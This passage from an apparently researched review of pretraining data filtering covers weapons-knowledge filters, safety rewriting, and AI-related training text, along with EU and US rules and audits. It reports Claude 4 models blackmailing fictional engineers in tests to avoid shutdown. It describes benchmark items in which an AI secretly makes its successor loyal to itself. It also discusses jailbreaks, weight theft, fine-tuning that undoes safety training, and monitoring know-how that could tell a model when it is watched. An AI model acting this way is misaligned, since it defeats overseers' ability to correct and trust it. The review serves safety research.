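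Stolen weights are a clear exception. A thief can remove the other safeguards but would still have to restore the filtered knowledge, which proved difficult in O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments on small models. The thief could also connect the model to a search engine, in which case the filter's remaining benefit would be that the model has to look up what it would otherwise know.

How much this matters depends on who steals the weights and what they do with them. Anthropic designed the security measures it introduced with Opus 4 to stop thieves other than governments. A government that got past them might already employ weapons scientists and gain little from the model's knowledge. The greater danger may be that a thief publishes the weights, which would put novices in the same position as users of an open-weight model. Anthropic judged this unlikely in its safeguards report.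 According to its February 2026 risk report, the company tests versions of its models with fewer refusals to estimate the worst that could happen after a theft or a highly effective jailbreak. An effective filter would make that worst case less severe.

Classifiers can also fail without an attack. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it expected its output classifiers to be down only rarely. An outage began that same month and lasted until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the biology classifiers and their logging of suspicious exchanges on the platforms where contractors evaluate Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a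 job with a vendor that supplied the contractors.

When Anthropic later searched the conversations, a model marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors gained unauthorised access to several models. For about two weeks, that access included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biology classifiers. Nobody took any model weights. Even so, Anthropic concluded that there were now more likely to be other failures of this kind that it didn't know about.

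No setting of this kind can switch off a pretraining filter, so a filtered model would have had less knowledge of dangerous subjects throughout both incidents. The redundancy argument fails in such cases, although a filter as weak as the one Chen and colleagues tested would probably have made only a modest difference. Chen and colleagues also built their filter with the same constitutional method that Anthropic uses for its deployment classifiers, so if the written rules omit a dangerous subject, both the filter and the classifiers could miss it.

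### O'Brien's reply and the two-model proposal

O'Brien replied to Wei that accounts from people inside AI companies are useful, but that Anthropic had left out details others would need to judge its conclusion. O'Brien wanted to know how much useful knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, and whether the filter was a simple blocklist or had several stages. It was also unclear whether the tests used textbook questions or practical tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run the broader experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

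The 2025 experiment answers some of these questions for narrow filtering. Chen and colleagues trained models, compared several filters and used multiple-choice tests. They do not report testing the broad filtering that Wei said would sacrifice too much science, and a developer's decision depends most on that part of the argument.

O'Brien reported that, in *Deep Ignorance*, replacing the removed documents with additional harmless biology prevented most of the damage to useful knowledge. Chen and colleagues kept their datasets the same size by drawing on a larger pool of documents, but they do not describe adding extra biology. If Anthropic's broader filters removed a great deal of biology without replacing it, some of the loss that Wei feared might be avoidable. Replacement can't prevent all of it, because harmless biology does not teach a virologist the dangerous details that some legitimate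 work requires.

O'Brien therefore proposed training two models from a shared base. The developer would pretrain a model on filtered data and duplicate it after midtraining. One copy would go straight to ordinary post-training and serve more than 99% of users. Its scientific knowledge might extend to the first year of a doctorate. The other copy would continue pretraining on the removed documents and other sensitive material before its own post-training, and only registered users, such as biologists, could use it. The developer would avoid a second complete pretraining run but would have to post-train, test and operate two models.

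Anthropic already gives users different levels of access to a single model. It exempts vetted organisations from some classifier restrictions, monitors their use and can turn the restrictions back on. This is cheaper and more flexible than training a second model, and an approved scientist gets the model's full knowledge immediately. However, everyone else uses the same model, so a jailbreak or an incorrect setting can expose that knowledge. In O'Brien's scheme, the same failure in the general model would expose less, although a thief who stole the specialist model would get the full knowledge.

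The proposal works best if few people need dangerous knowledge for legitimate purposes and the developer can identify them. A student, a doctor in a small clinic or a researcher from another field might need an answer that the general model cannot give but not qualify for the specialist model. Anthropic's approach does not avoid this problem entirely. The *Transparency Hub* notes that the safeguards on Opus 5.5 also restrict some biology research with both beneficial and harmful uses. But Anthropic can relax an overly strict classifier within days, whereas the developer of a filtered general model would have to train it further. If the general model can search the web, it will also need classifiers.

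## The case for adding and rewriting data to shape conduct

Developers who filter out text about weapons want to limit what a model can do. Some researchers who want to change what a model tends to do recommend keeping or rewriting some harmful text and adding examples of good conduct. They argue that a model trained without examples of abuse or fraud may not recognise a request for either.

### Learning from toxic text

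Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) reported an early sign of the problem in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They found that a developer choosing a toxicity filter may have to decide between a model that produces less toxic text and one that identifies it better. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of such choices but did not eliminate them.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether toxic text in pretraining could make a model easier to detoxify afterwards. The researchers trained models of about 1 billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned web corpus. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum they treated as almost completely toxic, in steps from 0% to 25%. They kept the amount of clean text the same for every model, so none could do worse because it had seen less of it.

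The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Steering means finding a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activations away from it as the model writes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of post-training, teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The table compares the model trained only on clean text with the one trained on 10% toxic text. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better for both.

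| Treatment | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% toxic data | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

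The model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model without treatment, but less toxic with every treatment. Strong steering damaged it more than the clean model, leaving it with a loss of 3.23, but weak steering was enough to make it less toxic than the strongly steered clean model, at a much lower loss. The benefit depends heavily on the method. Toxic data improved the results of supervised fine-tuning, which most developers use, by less than two points. Li and colleagues also report that 38.5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the toxic-data model after strong steering, compared with 46% against the clean model, but with only 200 prompts that difference could be chance.

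Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations, and a network with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j ≠ i

Here v(i) is a vector of length 1 pointing in the concept's direction. A value of 0 means the concept is perpendicular to all the others, and a value of 1 means it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the entanglement. If toxicity is rare in a filtered corpus, its direction may overlap with those of harmless concepts, and steering away from toxicity would then disturb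 those concepts too.

The evidence from the language models is less direct. Simple classifiers that read the activations of individual attention heads (components within each layer) were about one percentage point better on average at spotting toxic text when a quarter of the model's training data came from 4chan. This average gain is small, but more heads reached high accuracy, which matters because steering used only the best 30.

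The best proportion in these experiments was about 10%, but Li and colleagues do not expect that figure to hold for other models. The result is also less useful to developers who publish their weights, because users can turn off the steering and run the more toxic model without it.

### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also keep the information in a harmful document without keeping the document. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined this with several other changes to the data for a model of 1.7 billion parameters:

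- **Classifying.** Two classifiers rated web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). The researchers used the higher of the two scores, which favours recall.
- **Rewriting.** A language model rewrote harmful documents in 12 styles, such as podcasts and classroom lessons, and explained why the material was sensitive. A web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture, and the racism behind it, to a child. This produced about 100 billion tokens.
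- **Refusing.** The researchers turned the worst documents, those rated 4 or 5, into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with reasons. They then rewrote these dialogues as "moral education" articles.
- **Tagging.** They inserted a special marker at random places in harmful text, so that the model learned to predict the marker where the content was unsafe. A generation method called SafeBeam uses this by comparing several possible continuations and discarding the half most likely to lead to the marker.

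All the models then had the same kind of post-training, including examples of refusal. They differed little at that point, with harmful requests succeeding 1.6% of the time with the ordinary model and 0.7% with the safety-pretrained one. The difference became larger when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after this fine-tuning, with each change added to the previous ones.

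| Pretraining data | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rewritten text | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education | 23.0% |
| Adding tags and SafeBeam | 8.3% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. Adding rewritten text more than reversed that, and adding refusals lowered the rate of compliance with harmful requests by another 8.5 points. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain. They give the resulting rate as 20.0% in their text and 23.0% in their chart, but on either figure rewriting and refusals each lowered the rate more. The largest drop came from tags and SafeBeam. Tagging during pretraining mattered, because a model trained on the tags only in post-training still complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training. But SafeBeam works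 only if whoever runs the model uses it, so a developer who releases open weights cannot count on that last improvement.

Rewriting also takes far more compute than filtering. By the usual rules of thumb, generating 100 billion tokens with the 8-billion-parameter rewriting model takes about a quarter as much compute as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. The share would be much smaller for a frontier model, since rewriting a given corpus takes the same compute regardless of the size of the model trained on it.

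The same research group varied the timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* Models that saw only safe text throughout pretraining were again the least safe before post-training. With ordinary text generation, the safest models saw safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, then the rewritten, refusal and tagged data. SafeBeam worked best when the added data was included from the start. Including it from the start also separated harmful from harmless text more clearly in the model's activations. Models that received the added data earlier also saw more of it, but safety did not rise steadily with the amount, so timing itself probably matters.

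These experiments measured a small model's propensity to comply. They are good evidence that removing abusive text is a poor way to teach refusal. They also fit the finding by O'Brien and colleagues that a model filtered for toxicity was easier to corrupt with examples in the prompt. They don't show that a model needs to read about making pathogens to refuse to help with it, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that models can still learn to refuse requests about a subject filtered from their data.

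### Text about AI itself

Training data also contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. A pretrained model continues a text in the way its training data makes likely, so if a prompt casts it as an AI, it may behave like the AIs in that data. Researchers call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment.

Anthropic suspects that something similar happened with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chat and did not cover agents using tools. They think that in situations outside that training, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, probably from science fiction, about how AIs behave.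 In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 550 billion tokens, including annealing, and the models differed in what they read about AI:

- One had ordinary, unfiltered data.
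- One had data from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, along with stories of other intelligent machines behaving badly. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.
- Two had unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. In one model's documents the AIs chose well, and in the other's they chose badly.

The researchers measured conduct with 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the 2,671 questions whose scenarios the synthetic documents covered. The last column gives the results when a prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

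| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| AI text removed, well-behaved AIs added | 4% | 16% | 7% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model had at most a slight preference for the aligned action, and the documents about badly behaved AIs removed that preference. The 14-point gap between the unfiltered and filtered models shows the effect of ordinary writing about AI, but it may have other causes, because the blocklist also caught technical and military articles and the researchers could do only one training run for each dataset.

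After post-training, however, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved better than the unfiltered one, much as toxic text made Li and colleagues' models easier to detoxify. But when Tice and colleagues added the same kind of documents only during annealing, misaligned choices rose to 67% before post-training and were still at 42% after it, even with the prompt. Developers may therefore have more reason to worry about such text late in pretraining than early on.

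### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

Adding accounts of well-behaved AIs reduced misaligned choices much more than removing text about AI did. Once those accounts were in the data, filtering made little difference to the rate of misaligned choices, and after post-training it was as likely to raise the rate slightly as to lower it. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had little to guide it because its training data contained so little about AIs in high-stakes situations. But many of the added documents describe an AI considering the misaligned action and explain why it decides against it.

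Adding text is also more practical. Generating a billion tokens cost about $500, and a developer can train an existing model on them. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding 500 million synthetic tokens in a brief extra stage after annealing. After post-training, that model made misaligned choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that saw the documents throughout pretraining. The average score on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 47% when the documents were added late, and to 45% when they were included throughout.

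The added documents closely resembled the test, which may account for much of their effect. The rate before post-training still fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 further questions, which were drawn from a textbook and not used to write any documents. But a language model wrote these questions in the same format as the others. Fiction, including classic novels rewritten to give the characters a loyal AI companion, worked much less well.

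Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction. They trained pretrained models further on stories of AIs behaving admirably and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Although the stories were not about blackmail, training on them and the documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

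It is less clear how early such data needs to start. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model write short first-person reflections on the values at stake in about 10% of pretraining documents. Half of those documents were harmful. They compared models trained on the reflections throughout pretraining with models trained on them only at the end, and with a model trained on filtered data.

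Late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, and both beat filtering. But only early reflections improved results on values, with models making fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that their training had not targeted. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much data. Tice and colleagues may have found late training sufficient because their documents covered the tested situations directly, whereas Minder and colleagues tested whether a model could apply general principles to new situations.

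### How much pretraining matters after post-training

The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a finished model's values. The group has a stake in the question, since it writes scenarios about misaligned AI and critics have told it to stop. When Claude 4 was current, the group pointed out that Claude mostly behaved like the assistant Anthropic had trained it to be, not like a science-fiction robot. It also cited an Anthropic experiment in which fake documents describing Claude as a cheat made the model cheat more on a difficult task, but almost any post-training aimed at the model's behaviour sharply reduced this tendency. The group expects post-training to matter even more as companies use more compute for reinforcement learning.

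In Tice and colleagues' models, a gap of 25 percentage points in the rate of misaligned choices between the unfiltered model and the one trained with good examples remained after more than 2 million supervised conversations and a round of DPO. But their post-training did not include reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about misuse, so it was not a strong test of what a developer's post-training could do. OLMo 2 7B, an open model from outside the experiment, made misaligned choices only 8% of the time with the same prompt, about as often as their best models.

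Anthropic's results also show that well-chosen post-training data can sharply reduce misaligned behavior. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, and misaligned actions across three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. Training on ten times as many tokens of examples in which the model simply declines to misbehave, in situations much like the tests, lowered the rate only to 15%. Adding explicit ethical reasoning to such examples lowered it to about 3%. Explaining the reasons for good conduct therefore seems to help in post-training as well as in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues found that the two kinds of data work better together, but they say that neither replaces good reinforcement learning.

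Pretraining and post-training can also work against each other. The benefits of Minder and colleagues' reflections shrank when the post-training conversations did not express the same values. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, post-training slightly raised the rate of misaligned choices in the model trained on good examples, from 9% to 13% without the prompt. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch in subject matter, since their documents concern deception and power-seeking while the post-training safety examples concern toxic or dangerous requests.

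### What added data leaves in place

A more basic objection is that teaching a model to behave well does not remove anything it knows. Maini and colleagues designed their rewriting to preserve the facts in a harmful document. Preserving the facts is sensible for the history of lynching, but adding a warning to a laboratory protocol for a dangerous virus would not make it any less useful to an attacker. A developer worried about such knowledge still has to filter it out of the training data or control access to the model.

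Conduct taught in pretraining can also weaken with later fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues pretrained a model on data that included rewritten text, refusals and moral education. It complied with 0.7% of harmful requests at first, but with 23% after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics. Tice and colleagues' models changed less in a similar test. Their rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly the same through more than 700 million tokens of fine-tuning on Python code and multiple-choice questions.

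But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports, all of them began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The models that had read about well-behaved AIs did no better than the rest. Someone who has the weights could fine-tune a model this way deliberately, and a developer could do it by accident, since filters on post-training data can miss harmful examples. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, by comparison, still lagged behind an unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of training on the biology they had missed.

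Tice and colleagues suggest adding accounts of good conduct, giving context to existing accounts of bad conduct, and filtering out only especially harmful material. One candidate for removal is detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. But a model that knows little about monitoring would be less useful to researchers trying to improve monitoring.

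## Whether laws should require data filtering

The developers of the models described so far chose whether to filter and what to remove. Governments could narrow that choice by requiring developers to remove certain material, describe what they removed, or publish a plan for managing risks. The European Union and California already require some description or planning, and laws in New York and Illinois will too from the start of 2027. None of the laws discussed here requires a developer to remove dangerous scientific knowledge from a general-purpose model's training data.

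### The dispute over a duty to filter

Supporters of a filtering requirement want regulation to apply before a model is finished. A regulator that waits until then can only require safeguards around knowledge the model already has, and users can strip those safeguards from an open-weight model. Waiting can also be expensive. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not notice a faulty filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. Filtering takes little compute. O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter added less than 1% to the compute used for training. Filtering also leaves records that an inspector can examine later, such as keyword lists, thresholds and counts of removed documents.

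A legal duty would also set a minimum standard for all developers. Reflection, which released the open-weight model Beam in November 2026, rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model did not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam scored 48.5% on a molecular biology test on which 33% is enough to beat the median expert, but seven of the 12 other models tested scored higher. If every developer judges its model against those already available, none has much reason to be the first to remove training data unless the law requires all of them to do so.

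Critics reply that a duty to filter would test whether developers made an effort rather than whether their models were safe. OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss was reportedly ineffective, and a filter built by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic lost its benefit when they added a second classifier. Both filters would satisfy a rule that only required developers to use one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses a related problem called "safetywashing", in which an organisation reports figures that suggest safety without improving it. The paper recommends that disclosure duties focus on real safety outcomes.

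A loosely worded law might make models less safe. If it required developers to remove "harmful content", they would have to remove abusive text as well as weapons knowledge, and Maini and colleagues' small model complied with more harmful requests when it had trained only on safe text. A precise definition would be hard to write because, as Casper and colleagues note, whether a text is harmful depends on its context, and web text comes in many languages.

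Critics also doubt that a duty to filter would cover enough developers. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is located, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But European regulators have little power over a company with no business in Europe, and they cannot recall copies of an open-weight model such as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. People who fine-tune a model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so most users who taught a filtered model the missing material would not have those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU's code of practice could still shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide.

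These objections apply most strongly to a rule that requires filtering. A rule that set a required level of safety and let developers choose the method would avoid several of them. Regulators would then need a way to measure safety, and multiple-choice tests such as WMDP only roughly indicate what a model could help someone do.

### What the laws require now

| Rule | Who must comply | Duty to filter | Duty to describe or plan |
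|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems | No, but data must meet quality standards | Must manage and document data preparation |
| AI Act, public training-data summary | All providers of general-purpose models | No | General description of steps against illegal content |
| AI Act, technical documentation | Providers of general-purpose models, with an exception for many open-source ones | No | Curation methods, including filtering |
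| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signatories with the most advanced models | No, filtering is an optional example | All safeguards and their limits |
| AI Act, ban on abusive imagery | Providers of AI systems | No, but they need adequate safeguards | None specific to filtering |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No | Published safety framework |

Article 10 is the AI Act's main rule on data quality, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data for these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Providers must also look for harmful biases and correct them. They have to manage data cleaning too, but the purpose of the rules is to make systems work accurately and fairly. The completeness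 requirement could even count against removing toxicology from the training data of a medical system that advises on poisoning.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems whose uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The dates appear in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

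A separate rule requires providers of all general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) includes a section on removing content that is illegal under EU law, such as terrorist material and child sexual abuse material. Providers must describe their removal measures in general terms, but the Commission calls the measures only "advisable". Virology papers are legal, so a filter for dangerous biology falls outside this section, although a provider may mention such a filter voluntarily.

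The summary also would not show how much a filter removed. Providers report the size of their data after processing by choosing one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion text tokens. The Commission kept the template general partly to protect trade secrets, including exactly how companies curate data. Its AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the summary properly, and providers that don't comply can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

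The Act comes closest to requiring a description of filtering in its rules on technical documentation, which a provider must give to the AI Office on request. Annex XI, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, lists "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)" among the required contents, along with the number of data points and how the provider selected them. A parallel annex, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also entitles companies that build on the model to information about how its data was curated.

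Open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. The exemption therefore covers some of the models for which filtering matters most. Even a large model can fall near the line. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token, and its pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six operations per active parameter per token:

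6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a third of the threshold. A later four-week run of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips may have raised the total above it.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to doing so, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The chairs who led the drafting wrote, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these obligations. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as American signatories of the Code, and xAI as having signed only the safety chapter.

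Signatories to the Code must use appropriate safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning. Filtering is the first of eight safeguards listed as examples, so a signatory may choose others instead. The Code's example of data to remove is text that could give a model bad propensities, such as reasoning traces that misrepresent how a model reached its answer. The experimental evidence is stronger for filtering out technical knowledge, which this example does not mention. A signatory that filters for safety must describe the filter and its limitations in a report to the AI Office.

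The Digital Omnibus also introduced a rule under which safeguards are judged by their results. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the ban also covers systems made for other purposes if they lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material "without requiring significant technical modification". *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists data cleaning as a possible safeguard, alongside refusal training and output filters. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

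This gives developers of open-weight image models a reason to filter their data, because users can switch off an output filter with a small edit that may not count as significant modification. Legislators could write a similar rule for weapons knowledge, but it would be harder to enforce, because a regulator can recognise a banned image more easily than it can judge whether an answer about virology would help an attacker.

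The three American state laws rely on planning and disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and apply safeguards. Developers must follow this framework and may not make materially false statements about how they manage those risks. A developer that promises in its framework to filter training data is therefore legally required to do it, which also gives companies a reason to limit what they promise.

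New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A safety framework can satisfy these laws without including data filtering. The Frontier Model Forum found that only some of its member companies include it in theirs.

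### What developers disclose

Much of what outsiders know about filters comes from what developers choose to publish. The table compares three releases against the strong filter from *Deep Ignorance*, a research project that published its methods and results in detail.

| Model | What the filter removed | How much | Method | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Duplicates, sexual content and personal data | Not given in its safety chapter | "Automated filtering", without details | Not given in its safety chapter |
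| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not specified | Not given | Deduplication and classification | Not given |
| gpt-oss | Hazardous biosecurity knowledge | Not given | Filters reused from GPT-4o | Reportedly ineffective |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Biology documents matching a blocklist | 8.42% of pretraining documents | Two or more of 6,178 terms | WMDP biology score fell from 43.0% to 35.4%, without guessable questions |

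Reflection is much more precise about Beam's later safety training. It trained a separate safety model and transferred that model's behaviour to Beam. Safety examples made up 1.6% of the safety model's supervised training data, and safety tasks had a weight of 5% in its reinforcement learning. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Readers can use these test results to judge how the finished model behaves, but not whether the pretraining filter contributed anything.

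Casper and colleagues found that the documents developers publish with their models often omit how much data the filter removed and how much compute the filtering took. OpenAI's disclosure about gpt-oss is more useful than the other two because it names a dangerous subject and comes with a test result. But the result was unfavourable, and a company can avoid such embarrassment by giving no details. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively. It suggests independent audits, checks by the platforms that host models, and benchmarks run by outside researchers.

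There are also good reasons to keep some details private. For instance, an attacker could use a full blocklist to learn which material to restore. Giving an auditor confidential access would avoid this problem and still let someone outside the company check the claim.

### What an auditor would need

An auditor would first need a written definition of the content the filter is meant to remove. A developer that claims to have removed "bioweapons content" could mean a few laboratory protocols or most of virology, and a filter can do well on one definition and badly on the other. The AI Act's technical documentation should give the AI Office some description of the filter, but the Act does not specify how precise that description must be.

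The auditor would also need samples of the removed and the retained documents. The removed ones show the filter's precision, which is the share of them that are real targets. If that share is 44%, experts who read 400 of them at random can estimate it to within about five percentage points.

Recall is harder to check, because the targets the filter missed are scattered among everything it kept. In the earlier example of a corpus of 100 million documents, a filter with 98% recall left 20,000 targets among roughly 98 million documents, or about one in 4,900. An auditor who read 15,000 retained documents at random would expect to find about three. If recall were only 90%, the auditor would expect to find about 15.

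A sample of that size could therefore distinguish a good filter from a mediocre one, but only if the readers made very few mistakes. If they wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, they would count 15 harmless documents as targets. Concentrating on documents that scored just below the filter's threshold would reduce the reading, but it could miss whole categories that the classifier does not recognise, such as dangerous material in a language it handles poorly.

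None of the rules above expressly requires developers to keep the documents they filter out, give an auditor samples of training data, or report a filter's error rates. Signatories of the Code must give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, but these samples contain the model's answers rather than its training data.

Even with accurate error rates, an auditor would need a comparison model, trained in the same way on unfiltered data, to measure what the filter did to the model. O'Brien and colleagues could afford to train one because their models were small, but a second training run for a frontier model would cost far more. A developer could instead test the same filter on two small models, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data, although the effect might differ in a larger model.

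The Code requires signatories to compare how much risk the model poses with its safeguards in place and when testers draw out its full abilities. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of a pretraining filter, because the filter affects the model in both conditions.

If a model's weights are open or might be stolen, the auditor also needs to test the model after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning should use the most effective training text available, which O'Brien and colleagues found may not be the text that the filter removed. The Code comes closest to requiring such tests, because signatories must show that their safeguards are robust enough for the way they release the model. But it sets no minimum amount of fine-tuning data and no maximum score afterwards, so two signatories could meet the requirement with very different tests.

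The AI Office can fill some of these gaps case by case. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including by evaluating a model itself. The audits in Illinois may provide another check from 2028, but probably only where a developer's own framework mentions filtering.

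## Can dangerous knowledge be separated from useful knowledge?

Supporters and critics of data filtering disagree first about how well a filter can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did little harm to general ability in small models, while Wei expected an effective filter to remove too much scientific knowledge. Both could be right, because the result depends on how precisely a developer can separate unwanted text from the rest and how much a model can infer from what remains.

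### Filtering documents or tokens

A document filter keeps or removes a whole document, but few documents cover only one topic. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford studied this problem using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their document classifier marked 18% of the documents in an educational web corpus as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing those documents would also discard the nonmedical half. In 37% of all documents, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical, so at least 19% of documents passed the filter despite containing that much medical text.

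Such fragments can teach a model something. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

A token filter scores each word or piece of a word in its context, so "virus" counts as medical in an article about influenza but not in one about computer security. In the sentence "She took warfarin to prevent clots and flew home on Friday," a token filter might mark "warfarin to prevent clots" and leave the rest unmarked. The developer can then treat the marked tokens in one of two ways.

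Loss masking leaves the marked tokens in the text but excludes them from the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, so the model does not learn to predict them. The text stays coherent because the model can still read these tokens when it predicts "flew home", but it may also learn something about warfarin from them. Token removal excludes the marked tokens from the loss too, and replaces each one with a placeholder. The model never sees the medical words, but the text has gaps.

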